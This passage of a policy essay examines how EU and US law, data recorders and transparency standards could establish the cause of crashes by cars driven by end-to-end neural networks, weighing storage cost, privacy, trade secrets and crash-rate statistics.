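Article 9 lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could help when a file is full of internal codes.

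Under Article 10, a manufacturer's failure to disclose evidence it had to disclose is one ground for presuming that its product was defective. The failure need not be in bad faith. In Miami, by contrast, Judge Bloom refused to treat a defect as established partly because she found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the file deliberately. A European court facing a similar failure could presume a defect, and Tesla would then have to rebut the presumption.

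A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The injured person must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. In the hypothetical crash, an empty object list and images in which the vehicle is visible might be enough for a court to apply this presumption.

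The directive can therefore settle who pays when no expert can explain a network, but the cause remains unknown. It also imposes no general duty to record data. A manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but if the car never saved its object list, the manufacturer has no list to disclose.

### Whether the EU AI Act reaches cars

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. However, these duties do not apply directly to the software in type-approved cars.

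This is because, under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by certain older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle approval regulations. The logging duty in Article 12 and the transparency duty in Article 13 are not among them. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules on AI safety components. The Commission could use this to require logging or transparency for cars, but manufacturers have no such duty until it does.

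The Act's right to an explanation does not help crash victims either. Article 86 concerns decisions about people made with AI systems on a separate list, which covers areas such as employment and credit but not a car's braking decisions.

### Proposals for a duty to explain

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

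A carmaker could fit an ethical black box to a car driven by an end-to-end network. The recorder could save the camera frames, the car's speed and route, the planned trajectory and the commands to the brakes and steering. Internal status is harder to define. The network's activations take up a lot of storage and have no labels, so it would be more useful to save the software version and the contents of the network's memory at the start of the recording. The recorder would therefore mainly let investigators rerun the network on the recorded data, and would not by itself show why the network acted as it did.

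IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A regulator could choose a level for each group. At the higher levels, investigators must be able to find out why the system acted, as well as what it did.

For an end-to-end network, the effect of such a requirement would depend on what counted as a reason. There are at least three possibilities:

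- **A written reason for each manoeuvre.** A vision-language model can already produce one. But the rule would accept text whose meaning had no effect on the driving, as with ORION.
- **A trajectory computed only from readable quantities.** This would require a concept-based model, which plans from named items such as "vehicle in lane". Many manufacturers would have to redesign their software, and an investigator would still not know why a value was wrong.
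- **An explanation method with a known error rate.** The manufacturer would have to show that its method finds the right cause in networks with deliberately inserted faults. This is the only version that tests whether explanations are faithful, but no method for driving networks has yet passed such a test.

A general duty to make the software's reasons interpretable would therefore be premature. Manufacturers could meet a weak version with plausible-sounding explanations, and might be unable to meet a strict one. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to keep the exact version of the software involved in a crash and re-run it with changes chosen by an independent investigator. This would show whether tail lights, a missing label or a false map entry made a difference, without anyone having to interpret the network's activations.

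### Cost and memory

The storage needed depends heavily on what the car records. Ten status items of one byte each, recorded ten times a second for 20 seconds, take up about 2,000 bytes. A list of 30 objects at 20 bytes each, recorded the same way, would need about 120,000 bytes. Uncompressed video from eight cameras would need billions of bytes.

An airbag module could probably store the status items with modest changes. NHTSA estimated that moving to 20-second recordings would cost from $0.87 per vehicle with a software update to $2.20 with new hardware, or $13 million to $34 million a year for the industry. The driving computer would be a better place to store the object list and images. If it wrote them to permanent memory throughout the drive, it would not have to save everything on reserve power after an impact.

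The benefits are harder to measure. NHTSA could not estimate how many lives the longer recordings would save, because the data help only when someone uses them to improve a car or a rule. The Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $12.5 million in 2022, so a measure costing $34 million a year would need to prevent about three deaths a year to break even. Homendy gives an early estimate of 39,345 US road deaths in 2024. This makes the cost of status data a weak objection, although it does not show that better records would save three lives.

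### Privacy and trade secrets

Recording more data also raises more privacy concerns. One anonymous commenter on the event data recorder (EDR) rule asked for limits on third-party access and stronger security. NHTSA replied that Part 563 does not require EDRs to record personally identifiable data and that EDRs keep data only after a trigger. It added that under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, EDR data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others can access it only under limited exceptions.

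That reply is adequate for a list of system faults but less convincing for camera images, which can show a driver's face, a home address or the people on a pavement. The Act refers to data kept by an EDR, so it may not protect images stored in a driving computer or on a manufacturer's servers. A duty to record images would need its own limits on how long anyone could keep them and who could see them.

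Security measures can protect the owner's access to crash data while restricting other people's. IEEE's vehicle technology group warned NHTSA that someone could use a car's diagnostic port after a crash to take or delete the data. It recommended encrypted digital keys that would block tampering but still give access to the owner and anyone with a legal right to the data.

Manufacturers have a stronger claim to secrecy over their network weights and source code than over what a car detected in a particular crash. An investigator can learn that the software detected no vehicle ahead without learning how to build the detector. A supervised test bench can also replay the crash data while keeping the weights encrypted. Publishing everything would give competitors more than an investigation requires, but that does not justify withholding the data from investigators or plaintiffs.

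### Standards that age, and software that might drive worse

Technical lists go out of date. The NTSB noted in 2022 that the Part 563 elements had not changed since 2006, apart from minor updates to the rule, even though Level 2 systems had become common. A rule written today around bounding boxes and object labels might suit modular software but make little sense for a network that never produces them.

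Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying what the record must allow an investigator to do. For example, a rule could require enough data to reproduce the planned trajectory to within a set error for the last 20 seconds before a crash. A modular system might comply by saving the messages between its modules, and an end-to-end network by saving sensor frames and its memory. A short fixed list of required data would still be useful for system status, because whether the system was on matters for any design.

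Developers may also fear that interpretability rules would make cars drive worse. If a planner can use only named quantities, it loses any information in the image that nobody named. Performance fell slightly in both the GTRS and Pinocchio experiments, but these used research models, and nobody knows how such losses would affect crash rates. The objection applies to rules that change how the network computes its trajectory. Saving a copy of the network's inputs and outputs need not affect the driving, provided the recorder does not slow the driving computer.

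### Crash rates, safety cases and single crashes

The most serious objection is that explanations are the wrong measure of safety. If an automated car crashes much less often than a human driver, a regulator could reasonably approve it without understanding its network. People accept human drivers on similar terms, since nobody can inspect a driver's brain and a driver's own account of a crash may be wrong. Requiring explanations could even lead to more deaths if it delayed a safer car.

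This is a good argument about whether to allow a fleet on the road, provided that the rates are reliable. Fatal crashes are rare, so measuring them takes a great deal of driving. If a fleet has r fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance of having none in m miles is:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rm)

Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Software that was equally dangerous would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its software was safer than the human average. If it updated the software every month and drove 10 million miles a month, each version would have a 90% chance of having no fatal crashes even if it was no safer than a human. Crashes with minor injuries are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles, but they may have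 different causes from fatal ones.

An average can also hide a specific weakness. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 crashes over a certain distance, ten of them with unlit stopped vehicles, while an automated fleet would have 119 over the same distance, 20 of them with unlit stopped vehicles. The fleet would crash 88% less often overall but hit unlit stopped vehicles twice as often. The overall rate justifies using the fleet, but it does not reveal a fault that an update might fix.

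A crash rate also cannot show what happened in a particular crash. The family of someone killed by a car in an automated fleet would want to know whether the car detected the person and whether a defect caused the death. The car could have a defect even if the fleet is safer than human drivers overall, or it could have done everything possible and still hit someone who stepped out too late. The fleet's crash rate would be the same in either case, so only evidence from that crash can show which happened.

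A safety case helps connect the two kinds of evidence. The SELF DRIVE bill would require manufacturers to explain how their systems detect and respond to the vulnerable road users they are likely to encounter. If Uber had claimed that its test vehicles could do this, the log from the Tempe crash would have disproved the claim, because the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Without records of what the software detected, a regulator may know that a crash happened but not which claim in the safety case was wrong.

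Fully explaining one crash would not show how the rest of the fleet performs. Suppose investigators proved that the hypothetical car ignored the stopped vehicle because that vehicle's lights were off. They would have found a real fault, but they would not know how often cars in the fleet encounter unlit vehicles, how many they miss, or whether a repair would make them brake for shadows. To find out, they would need to replay many other scenes and then collect mileage and crash counts for the repaired version.
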